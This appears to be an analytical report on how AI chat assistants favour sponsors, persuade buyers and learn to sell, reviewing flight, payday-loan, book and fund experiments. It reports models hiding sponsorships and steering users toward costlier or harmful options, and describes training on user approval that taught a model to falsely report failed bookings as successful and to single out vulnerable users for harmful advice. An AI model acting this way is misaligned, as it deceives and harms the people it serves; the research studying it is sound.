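| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 98% |

In the second test, Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops. The models favoured sponsors through what they added or left out. On average across models, 65 percent of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship, and 21 percent concealed the price. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one in 96 percent of such replies. Because sponsors were chosen at random, an even-handed assistant would favour the sponsored flight at most half the time.

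Of the five models, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended sponsors least often, and it almost never praised the sponsored flight more than unsponsored ones. But it was also the least likely to tell customers about the sponsorship. The system prompt contained no instructions about disclosure.

Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. For poorer customers, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of sponsored recommendations is 27 percent in the introduction, 0 percent in the main results and 8 percent in an appendix. The 8 percent is probably right, because averaging it with the appendix's 65 percent for richer customers gives the reported average of 37 percent. According to the text, Claude 4.5 Opus brought up the sponsored flight with 28 percent of poorer customers and 50 percent of richer ones, but the rates in the results table are between 56 and 90 percent.

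### Richer and poorer customers

The models recommended the sponsored flight to richer customers 64.1 percent of the time and to poorer ones 48.6 percent of the time. The prompt described richer customers as, for example, neurosurgeons or senior attorneys, and poorer ones as fast-food or warehouse workers. The gap may partly reflect the purpose of the trip, because the richer customers were going to a concert or on holiday, while the poorer ones had a family problem or some other urgent matter.

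Reasoning widened the gap by raising the rate for richer customers by 17.5 percentage points and lowering it for poorer ones by 9, although the decrease was within the margin of error. Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended the sponsored flight with extended thinking, so its 28 percent average implies a rate of about 56 percent without it.

Wu and colleagues also tried stating how much money the customer had. When the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the sponsored one 21 percent of the time. When the customer could afford neither, they recommended the sponsored one 32 percent of the time.

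### Whether a larger commission mattered

A broker who weighs pay against the customer's loss should steer more when the pay is higher. To see whether language models do the same, Wu and colleagues told them that the booking site would earn 1, 10 or 20 percent of the sponsored ticket's price, and that the customer had between $400 and $200,000. They then fitted each model's choices to a formula:

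**log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission in dollars**

The log-odds are zero when the chance is 50 percent and increase with the chance. The model responds more to the customer's loss when β is larger and more to the site's gain when γ is larger. The formula measures the loss relative to wealth, so an extra $750 counts as 15 percent for someone with $5,000 and less than 0.4 percent for someone with $200,000. Wu and colleagues rescaled both terms to make β and γ comparable.

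With reasoning, 20 of the 22 models in this analysis had a positive β, meaning that they recommended the sponsored flight less often when it would cost the customer a larger share of their money. Sixteen had a positive γ, meaning that they recommended it more often when the commission was higher, but γ was smaller than β in all but one of those. For GPT-5.1, raising the commission by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a sponsored recommendation by about 1.4, while lowering the customer's relative loss by one standard deviation multiplied them by about 2.2. The response to commissions may be weak partly because some models already recommended the sponsor nearly every time.

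The published values of α, each model's underlying tendency to recommend the sponsor, appear to be probabilities, although the formula requires log-odds. Claude 4.5 Opus has an α of 0.00, which as log-odds would mean 50 percent. Yet the formula fits its choices perfectly with β and γ also at zero, which is possible only if it never chose the sponsored flight. An appendix table explicitly in probabilities also has nearly the same values. GPT-3.5's α of 0.86 therefore means 86 percent, not the 70 percent it would mean as log-odds.

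*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the commission test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 trials for each combination of commission and wealth. The table shows how often the model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

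The commission had almost no effect on what the models recommended. Their recommendations changed a lot with the customer's wealth, but most of that change was between customers with $500, who couldn't afford the sponsored ticket, and customers with $5,000, who could.

GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight about equally often at commissions of 1 percent and 20 percent. On a $1,350 ticket, the site earns $13.50 at 1 percent and $270 at 20 percent, while the customer loses $750 either way. A human intermediary who followed the decision rule in the first section and gave the customer's loss a weight of 0.1 would count it as $75, and so would recommend the cheaper flight at 1 percent and the sponsored one at 20 percent.

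Once the prompt includes an instruction to favour sponsors, a smaller commission may not improve the model's advice much. The size of the commission would matter earlier, when the company decides whether to write the instruction.

### Payday lenders

Wu and colleagues also tested payday loans, which could do more harm than an overpriced flight. These are small, short-term, expensive loans, often made to people with poor credit or an emergency. The researchers used the system prompt to ask ten models to promote two payday lenders "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". The user needed money for something like rent, a car repair or a brother's insulin.

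Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1 percent of trials. The other nine models did so in more than 60 percent, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next reached 100 percent with little or no reasoning. When models were told in the same wording to promote paid study services to a user with a maths problem, they all solved the problem. GPT-5.1 never mentioned the sponsors, while Gemini 3 Pro mentioned them in 39 percent of replies and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47 percent.

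In the replication by Maier and colleagues, a keyword search counted GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as promoting a payday lender in all 200 trials, and ten other models as doing so in 958 of 1,000. The search counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even in a warning. Maier and colleagues read 30 random replies and concluded that this inflated the count by less than 2 percent. Thirty replies are too few to show that, because even if none of them had been a warning, the true share of warnings could be as high as about 10 percent.

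Most of the 200 replies probably did suggest a payday loan, but suggesting one is not always steering. The keyword search did not distinguish replies that recommended the lender outright from replies that listed a payday loan last, after a payment plan with the landlord and help from a charity. The payday loan test was also the closest either study came to mortgage brokering, since neither gave a model two mortgages to choose between.

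### What a replication found

Maier and colleagues repeated all the main experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, ranging from 17 to 81 percent. All ten recommended it more often to richer customers. Two Qwen models, released in February and April 2026, had the highest rates, at 81 and 73 percent.

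Their first attempt produced very different numbers because of three mistakes in their own program:

- They used a language model to classify the replies, but its length limit was so short that it ran out of space before giving a verdict. The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7 percent, when they had expected about 65 percent.
- Some models put their answer in a field meant for reasoning, so the program stored a blank reply.
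- The classifier could see the models' private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt. It concluded that the customer knew about the sponsorship, and the rate of concealment came out at 3 percent instead of about 96 percent.

Following the original paper's description of its method would not have prevented any of these mistakes. Even after Maier and colleagues fixed them, the results depended on which model classified the replies. Three classifiers gave sponsored recommendation rates of 47, 65 and 71 percent for the same replies from the open-weight models. Small differences between models or studies therefore mean little, but the difference between Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude 4.5 Opus is too large to dismiss for this reason.

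Maier and colleagues report that their α for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.81, closely matches the original 0.86. But their α is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69 percent, compared with 86 percent in the original. The replication supports the general finding but not the original 86 percent figure.

### Asking for a neutral table

Maier and colleagues then added a short request to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

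| What the customer added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

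Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to act only in the customer's interest lowered its rate from 45 to 26 percent.

The request for a table worked best, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest flight, which was always the right answer in this test. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table did almost as well with the open-weight models, so the table itself may have added little.

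Teaching people to make such requests would probably help few borrowers, though Maier and colleagues see it as a cheap and powerful remedy. A borrower has to suspect a problem before asking for a neutral comparison, and many borrowers never get a second quote. "Cheapest" is also harder to define for a mortgage than for a flight, because the best combination of interest rate and fees depends on how long the borrower keeps the loan. A lender's own agent can tabulate only the loans it has, but a homeowner who gets a call about refinancing would need the table to include the existing mortgage and loans from other lenders.

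Maier and colleagues also expect comparison services to limit how much sponsors can overcharge, as they did for airfares. Trivago and LendEDU show that a comparison service can have the same conflict of interest. Maier and colleagues accept that neither remedy would help much with payday loans, since someone in financial distress can't shop around.

### Newer models and other kinds of influence

Newer models have since replaced most of those in the flight test, and no one appears to have published a repeat on the latest ones. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, but tested something narrower. Given two products, the model asked a simulated shopper one question about what mattered most. A separate recommender, which had no information about the sponsor, then chose a product based on the answer.

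When the prompt told GPT-6 Sol only that the platform benefited from one product and that the model should remain helpful, the final choice did not change in any of 40 cases. The share of sponsored choices rose from 40 to 70 percent when the prompt told the model to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's. Twelve of the 40 simulated shoppers ended up worse off, and none ended up better off.

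One of Li's examples shows how a fair-sounding question can steer a shopper. Headphones B are more comfortable than headphones A, the two have equal battery life, and A is much better on a third feature. The shopper cares mostly about that third feature, but the recommender asks only, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The shopper truthfully answers comfort, and the recommender picks B, although A would suit the shopper better. An automated check of 20 such conversations found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, so an auditor who reads only the answer and the recommendation could miss the steering.

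The result for the mild prompt is encouraging, but it does not show that GPT-6 Sol would do better than older models in the flight test. The model could influence the choice only through one question, and the prompt explicitly told it to stay helpful. Li's shoppers and products were also artificial, and all the cases used the same template.

According to Li, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) varied a different factor, the party a shopping agent acted for. Li gives the subtitle as *Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders*, which states the paper's main finding. If the role alone can tilt recommendations, describing an agent as the lender's representative could be enough to make it favour particular loans without being told to.

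An agent that works for the buyer and has no conflict of interest can still be steered by a marketplace that has one. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents that shopped for buyers on simulated marketplaces designed to steer them. Sponsored placement alone lowered the agents' performance by 36.7 percentage points.

### The obedience objection

In View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel writer Gary Leff argues that the flight test shows only that language models follow instructions, which he considers good for safety. A company told its assistant to favour certain airlines, and the assistant did. Leff adds that the result is not evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers real customers.

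Leff also questions the assumption that the cheapest flight is the best one, since some travellers would pay more for a better airline. Sponsors were chosen at random, so the sponsored airline was no better on average, which largely resolves this objection. But a model might still infer quality from a high price, especially for a rich customer. Trials with no sponsors in the prompt would show how often models choose the expensive flight anyway, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Maier and colleagues report any.

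Some of the evidence supports the obedience explanation, in which the bias comes from the instruction rather than the model. A model with its own stake in the commission should respond to its size, but most of these models responded little. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant has no reason to put one merchant's revenue first, and that its readiness to show alternatives makes it a weak salesperson. It recommends that merchants use separate agents with an openly commercial role.

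Other results are harder to explain as obedience. The instruction in the payday prompt was to promote only when necessary for the user's benefit, so a model could obey it fully by staying silent. Wu and colleagues also told models to act only in the customer's best interests. Most then recommended the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90 percent of the time, well above GPT-5.1's usual 50 percent. The prompt still contained the request to favour sponsors, so the instructions conflicted, but a model that simply obeyed the word "only" would have recommended the cheaper flight. The models were also never told to hide the sponsorship.

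A model can favour its maker's products even without instructions to do so. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports that when coding agents were free to choose, Anthropic's Claude used Anthropic's own software kit more than 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's nearly always. Codex mostly switched when told that the competitor's product was better, but Claude did not. These preferences could reflect what was most common in each model's training data, and they do not show that either company trained its model to sell.

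Models may also fail to recognise a conflict of interest. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a business decision in which ending a research programme would save enough money to earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. Models sometimes openly cited the bonus as a business reason for the decision, instead of treating it as an interest to set aside.

A model can steer customers without a motive of its own, because the steering can serve the company that owns it. A company that takes money to write a sponsorship instruction has a conflict of interest, and a model that follows the instruction gives customers advice shaped by that conflict. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes a similar point about assistants designed to keep users engaged. Correcting the model's replies does not remove the conflict, because the developer still has the same interest and controls the system.

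Leff is right that the experiments cannot show how often this happens. As Pouryousef and colleagues point out, such studies test only advertising that researchers designed. They measure what a model does after someone tells it to favour a sponsor, and companies rarely publish the instructions they give their models. How much a company's conflict of interest affects its customers also depends on which model it uses. With the same payday-loan prompt, a company that used GPT-5 Mini would have sent nearly every user to the payday lenders, while one that used Claude 4.5 Opus would have sent almost none.

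## Whether buyers follow a paid chatbot and notice it

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how many buyers follow a sponsored recommendation. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one free book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Software randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to count as sponsored.

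### Five ways to promote a book

The first experiment, in January 2026, had three groups. One used an ordinary search page that put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. Another used a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. The third used the same chatbot, instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

The second experiment, in February, tested two variations on persuasion. One group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. The other group used a chatbot instructed to hide its attempts to persuade.

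Participants then said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant noticed nothing.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
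| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with open persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Placement in the search results had no measurable effect, since readers chose a sponsored book about as often as the 20 percent expected by chance. With placement in the chat, they chose one slightly more often than chance, but not clearly more often than with search. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. The chat format and the order of the books therefore mattered much less than what the model said about the books.

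Placement can matter more in other markets, as it did on Trivago. But Trivago ranked offers for the same hotel, so users had little reason to look further, whereas books differ in subject and author.

The chatbots ran on five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between them within any group. In the flight-booking test, by contrast, some models favoured sponsors far more than others did. The book chatbots were told more explicitly to persuade, and a sponsored book cost the reader nothing extra, so there was less reason for a model to limit its promotion of sponsored books.

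### What the models said

Salvi and colleagues sorted the models' tactics into eleven types. Six made a book more appealing:

- praising it more than the catalogue description justified
- citing its popularity
- linking it to the reader's stated tastes
- making plausible claims that the catalogue could not confirm
- making false claims
- presenting the sponsorship as a sign of quality

The other five made a book less appealing:

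- adding caveats or warnings
- describing it flatly
- comparing it unfavourably with another book
- making unconfirmed negative claims
- making false negative claims

Under open persuasion, exaggerated praise was 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others, and appeals to the reader's tastes were 65 points more common. Outright false claims were only 3 points more common. The models wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. They were 55 points more likely to add caveats to the other books than to sponsored ones, and 42 points more likely to describe the other books flatly.

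The tactics that best predicted readers' choices were adding caveats about the unsponsored books and describing them flatly. When a model gave caveats about every unsponsored book and none about the sponsored ones, readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book than when it treated both alike. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics and may have adapted them to readers who were already easier to persuade. But it suggests that a check for false statements would miss much of what worked.

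When told to conceal their aim, the models toned down most of these tactics. They persuaded fewer readers, but the share who noticed any bias did not differ significantly from the share in the two groups where the system had only placed sponsored books first. A company that wanted to avoid complaints might accept persuading fewer customers.

### What a label changed

The warning and label lowered the share of readers choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so the label may have helped somewhat. The two groups also took part about two weeks apart. Even after a clear warning, more than half of the readers chose a sponsored book.

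The low detection rate in this group is harder to interpret, because some readers may have seen the labels without taking them as evidence that the chatbot's advice was biased. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that readers noticed which books were sponsored but did not consider this when judging what the chatbot said.

In the Federal Trade Commission's mortgage experiment, disclosure drove people away from good loans, but those participants saw a large dollar figure and had nobody trying to persuade them otherwise. The "Sponsored" label gave no amount and appeared with a persuasive description of the book.

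Other studies have found that people notice promotion more often, but that noticing it does not always protect them. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), an assistant based on GPT-4 promoted one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. About 61 percent of participants noticed the promotion. Switching the promoted product would have changed about 36 percent of choices, and the effect remained significant among participants who had noticed.

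Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, put product mentions into a chatbot's answers to everyday requests from 179 people. Even when the screen showed an advertising disclosure, 49 percent of participants noticed no ads, and very few clicked on the disclosure. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but called the practice manipulative once they learned about it.

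The ads in ChatGPT are separate from its answers, so they resemble the placement groups more than the persuasion groups. NAI's *Advertising in AI Chatbots* shows one from May 2026. It has "Sponsored" beside the advertiser's name, and its menu lets the user hide the ad, report it, learn more or ask ChatGPT about it. If the user asks ChatGPT about the ad, Salvi's results suggest that the model's instructions would matter more than the label.

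### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Salvi and colleagues then told them which books were sponsored and let them decide again.

| Group | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with open persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
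| Chat with persuasion, warning and label | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The first column shows no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion created genuine interest, since people could easily have given up a book they did not want. But about two thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book that typically cost $7, so most cared little about the book they chose. The figures also combine participants who chose sponsored books with those who did not.

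Most people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning of the sponsorship. In the open persuasion group, 26 of about 152 (roughly one in six) switched to the dollar, and 5 switched the other way.

The experiments measure how far a chatbot can influence a choice when researchers tell it to persuade, not how much financial harm it causes. The readers expected to get the book for free, although Salvi and colleagues later had to pay them its price in cash because they could not deliver the e-books. Software had picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the others on average, and a reader persuaded to take one might have liked it just as much as the alternative.

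### When the promoted product is worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, ran an experiment in which one option was always worse. Participants decided how much of a 100-unit income to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that followed the same made-up index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3 percent.

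Choosing fund A was a mistake for someone who invested all 100 units each time. Fund A invested 98 units and paid out 91 percent of their final value, equivalent to 89.2 units before growth. Fund B invested 94 and paid out 97 percent, equivalent to 91.2. Fund A therefore paid this person 2.2 percent less than fund B would have, however the index performed. Fund A was the better choice for anyone who invested 66 units or less.

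Without advice, 63.7 percent of participants chose the better fund. Others consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, told to promote one of the two funds, or a human who earned £2.50 if the participant chose a particular fund. The table shows how many chose the better fund.

| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no owner named | 87.2% | 34.4% |
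| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The same chatbot could greatly improve people's choices or make them much worse, depending on its instructions. When Greubel and colleagues simply asked the model to identify the better fund, it did so 99 percent of the time, so incompetence does not explain the bad advice.

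Chatbots also misled investors who were good at the task. Among those who had invested 67 units or more, 87.7 percent chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. Those who had invested less chose correctly only 28.1 percent of the time without advice, so they had the most to gain from a chatbot that promoted the better fund.

Investors using the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Knowing this made no significant difference, but they did not know which fund earned the bonus, so they could not tell which way to correct for it. A disclosure naming the fund might have worked better, though the labels on sponsored books named the product and had little clear effect.

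Choosing the worse fund also cost investors little, less than 10 pence on average under the experiment's payment formula. People might check a chatbot's advice more carefully with their pension at stake, since losing 2.2 percent of £50,000 would cost them £1,100.

### Shopping with a real budget

In a laboratory experiment for *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they did not spend. Some searched as usual, while others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products.

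The steering version raised average spending by more than €1, and its users did not detect the manipulation. Zac and Gal found no meaningful difference in quality, as measured by Amazon ratings. Ratings are a rough measure, since a shirt that lasts longer may be worth an extra euro without having a higher rating.

People who used ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini, which had not been told to sell anything, also spent more than those who searched, though the increase was smaller. Zac and Gal attribute part of the difference to the assistants' tendency to recommend well-known brands, while Amazon's search favours best sellers. An audit that attributed all extra spending to a commercial instruction would therefore exaggerate the instruction's effect.

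AI advice without a sponsor may benefit people. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, in *AI Financial Advice* (2026), asked a representative sample to write requests for help with saving and investing, then simulated a lifetime of following GPT-5.2's answers. People would hold larger savings buffers and more diversified share funds, and would reduce their shareholdings as they aged, broadly in line with standard economic theory. The simulation assumes that people follow the advice, but many would not.

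### AI compared with human persuaders

A chatbot can reach more people than a broker, and recent models also appear to be more persuasive. In the fund experiment, changing which fund the adviser promoted shifted the share of investors who chose the better fund by about 54 percentage points when the adviser was a chatbot and 31 when it was an ordinary person. The shift was 44 points with financial advisers, but only 200 investors consulted one, and the gap between these advisers and the chatbots is uncertain.

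The £2.50 commission was many times larger than the most the investor could lose. Under the decision rule in the first section, even an adviser who valued the investor's money as much as their own would have promoted the worse fund. The experiment therefore compares how well people and chatbots persuade, but cannot show whether a human adviser's conscience would protect investors better when the harm is serious.

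*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against people with more experience of persuasion. In one experiment, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm tried to persuade people by text chat to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence. The three-to-one ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

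In the other experiments, on political opinions, AI also beat debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. Its advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell the two apart.

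Earlier research found a smaller gap in persuasiveness between AI and people. Schneier on Security cites a 2023 review of 121 randomised trials in which AI was about as persuasive as people, and a later review of eight studies that found no significant difference overall. The 2023 review predates all the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

The donation effect was no longer detectable about four and a half months later, when the same people received another £1 to keep or give away. But a seller needs the persuasion to last only until the buyer pays or signs. Mortgage borrowers have more time to reconsider, since weeks can pass between the application and the closing.

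It is less clear how AI would compare with a good mortgage broker on the phone. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople might do better than the people they tested, and that customers may put more trust in someone they already know than in a stranger. Voice agents such as UWM's Mia also have to speak at a pace people can follow, so they lose much of the advantage AI has in text.

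## What happens when models are trained on sales

In the experiments with sponsored flights, books and funds, the commercial aim was in the prompt. A company can also build the aim into the model through reinforcement learning. The model writes many replies, software scores each one, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on what the score measures. The system prompt doesn't need an instruction to favour a product, so an auditor who reads it may find nothing wrong.

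### Two loans and two metrics

Suppose a lender's AI agent can recommend loan A, loan B, or no loan. Loan B costs the borrower more and earns the lender more.

| Advice | Borrowers who accept the loan | Lender earns per loan | Score if the metric is conversion | Score if the metric is revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take loan A | 30% | $3,000 | 0.30 | $900 |
| Take loan B | 26% | $5,000 | 0.26 | $1,300 |
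| Do not borrow | None | $0 | 0 | $0 |

Training on conversion would favour loan A, because more people accept it. Training on revenue would favour loan B, which earns an average of $1,300 per conversation, compared with $900 for loan A. Loan B would earn more as long as at least 18 percent of borrowers accepted it.

Conversion and revenue metrics both give good advice not to borrow a score of zero, the same as a clumsy pitch that drives the borrower away. Training on conversion therefore biases a model toward recommending a loan, as a flat commission biases a broker. Training on revenue does this too, and also biases the model toward whichever of the two loans brings in more revenue, as the yield spread premium did with brokers.

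The cheaper loan converts better here only because borrowers can see that it is cheaper. If they looked only at the first monthly payment, an expensive loan with low early payments, such as an option ARM, might convert better.

### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on a similar short-term signal, the thumbs up or thumbs down that a simulated user gave at the end of a conversation. In one test, users asked an assistant to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the assistant reported the error. After training, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded. In other cases it tried to talk them out of the trip.

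In another test, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, it learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else proper advice. The background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to pick out, but Williams and colleagues report that the result held without these clues.

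A sales agent that learned this pattern would treat most customers well and mislead the few who were least likely to object. It would also be hard to catch. If 2 percent of customers received bad advice, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36 percent chance of finding none. Reading the model's written reasoning might not help either, since it almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user.

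The users were simulated, and the researchers designed their feedback so that it could reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn from flawed feedback, not how often real users give it. Even so, models that had already had safety training began to behave harmfully within a few rounds.

### Training on simulated buyers' choices

The best-known experiment on sales itself is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). It used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. Each model wrote two sales pitches per product, with instructions to stay true to the description. GPT-4o mini played twenty buyers, who each picked the pitch they would buy from. The buyers had short biographies, many apparently based on film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard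 of Oz*.

El and Zou tried two training methods. The first, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to write pitches like the ones most buyers had picked. The second, text feedback, also trained it to predict the buyers' comments on both pitches. They then had the trained model compete against its untrained version on the test products and used GPT-4o to check the pitches for misrepresentation.

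In one example, the product was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch did not mention what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description.

In the paper's headline result, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The table gives the underlying figures and the results for a second set of simulated buyers, whose profiles included only age, sex, education level, income and type of area.

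| Simulated buyers | Model | Training method | Choices won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Biographies | Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
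| Demographic profiles | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama | Text feedback | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.23% |

The two headline figures appear to come from different training methods. The 6.3 percent gain in sales matches Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 percent. The 14.0 percent rise in misrepresentation matches Llama after text feedback, when sales rose by 5.9 percent. Every buyer had to pick one of two pitches and could not turn down both, so the 6.3 percent gain in sales is the number of percentage points by which the trained model beat an even split.

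The 14.0 percent rise is a change from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about three more in 1,024. GPT-4o ran its check three times. In two of the checks, it flagged 2.54 percent both before and after training, so the entire increase comes from the other, where the share rose from 1.76 to 2.73 percent. That is too little evidence to establish an effect for this model and method.

The results are more convincing together, because misrepresentation rose in all eight rows. The clearest case is Llama with text feedback and the second set of buyers, where misrepresentation was higher in every check after training than in any check before it. But larger rises in misrepresentation did not consistently come with larger gains in sales. Qwen misrepresented products more often with the first set of buyers but its sales barely rose, while with the second set it won 57.8 percent of choices with hardly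 any more misrepresentation. Training on sales may make a model less honest, even though these models did not seem to need dishonesty to sell more.

The automated check is also imprecise. It tested whether a pitch encouraged or excused unfair or deceptive business practices, rather than comparing each claim with the product description. Its results matched those of human reviewers on 18 of 20 sample pitches.

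El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants each compared pitches for 24 or 25 products, and they preferred those from the version trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. Because each person made many choices, this is weaker evidence than single choices from 925 people, but it suggests that a model can learn to persuade people by practising on simulated buyers. The test does not show whether the false claims helped.

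No one appears to have independently replicated the sales results. El and Zou ran similar tests on election speeches and social media posts, with mixed results. When they trained models to win likes, the share of posts with invented figures rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for Qwen but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent for Llama. OpenAI's fine-tuning service blocked training on the election task but allowed it on the sales task.

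The experiment tested how honestly a model describes a product, not whether it steers buyers. Both pitches were for the same product, no product carried a higher commission, and the model could not advise against buying anything.

### Training on profit

*Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) is the closest published work to training on revenue. The seller, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, had three similar products and negotiated separately with three simulated buyers. Each buyer could purchase at most one product, and the seller could send only seven messages in total. Its score was its profit as a share of the profit from selling all three products at list price. It lost a point for breaking a rule, such as quoting a price below cost.

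| Seller | Products sold | Share of possible profit earned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 66.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen after training | 64.7% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 73.4% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 78.1% | 31.5% |

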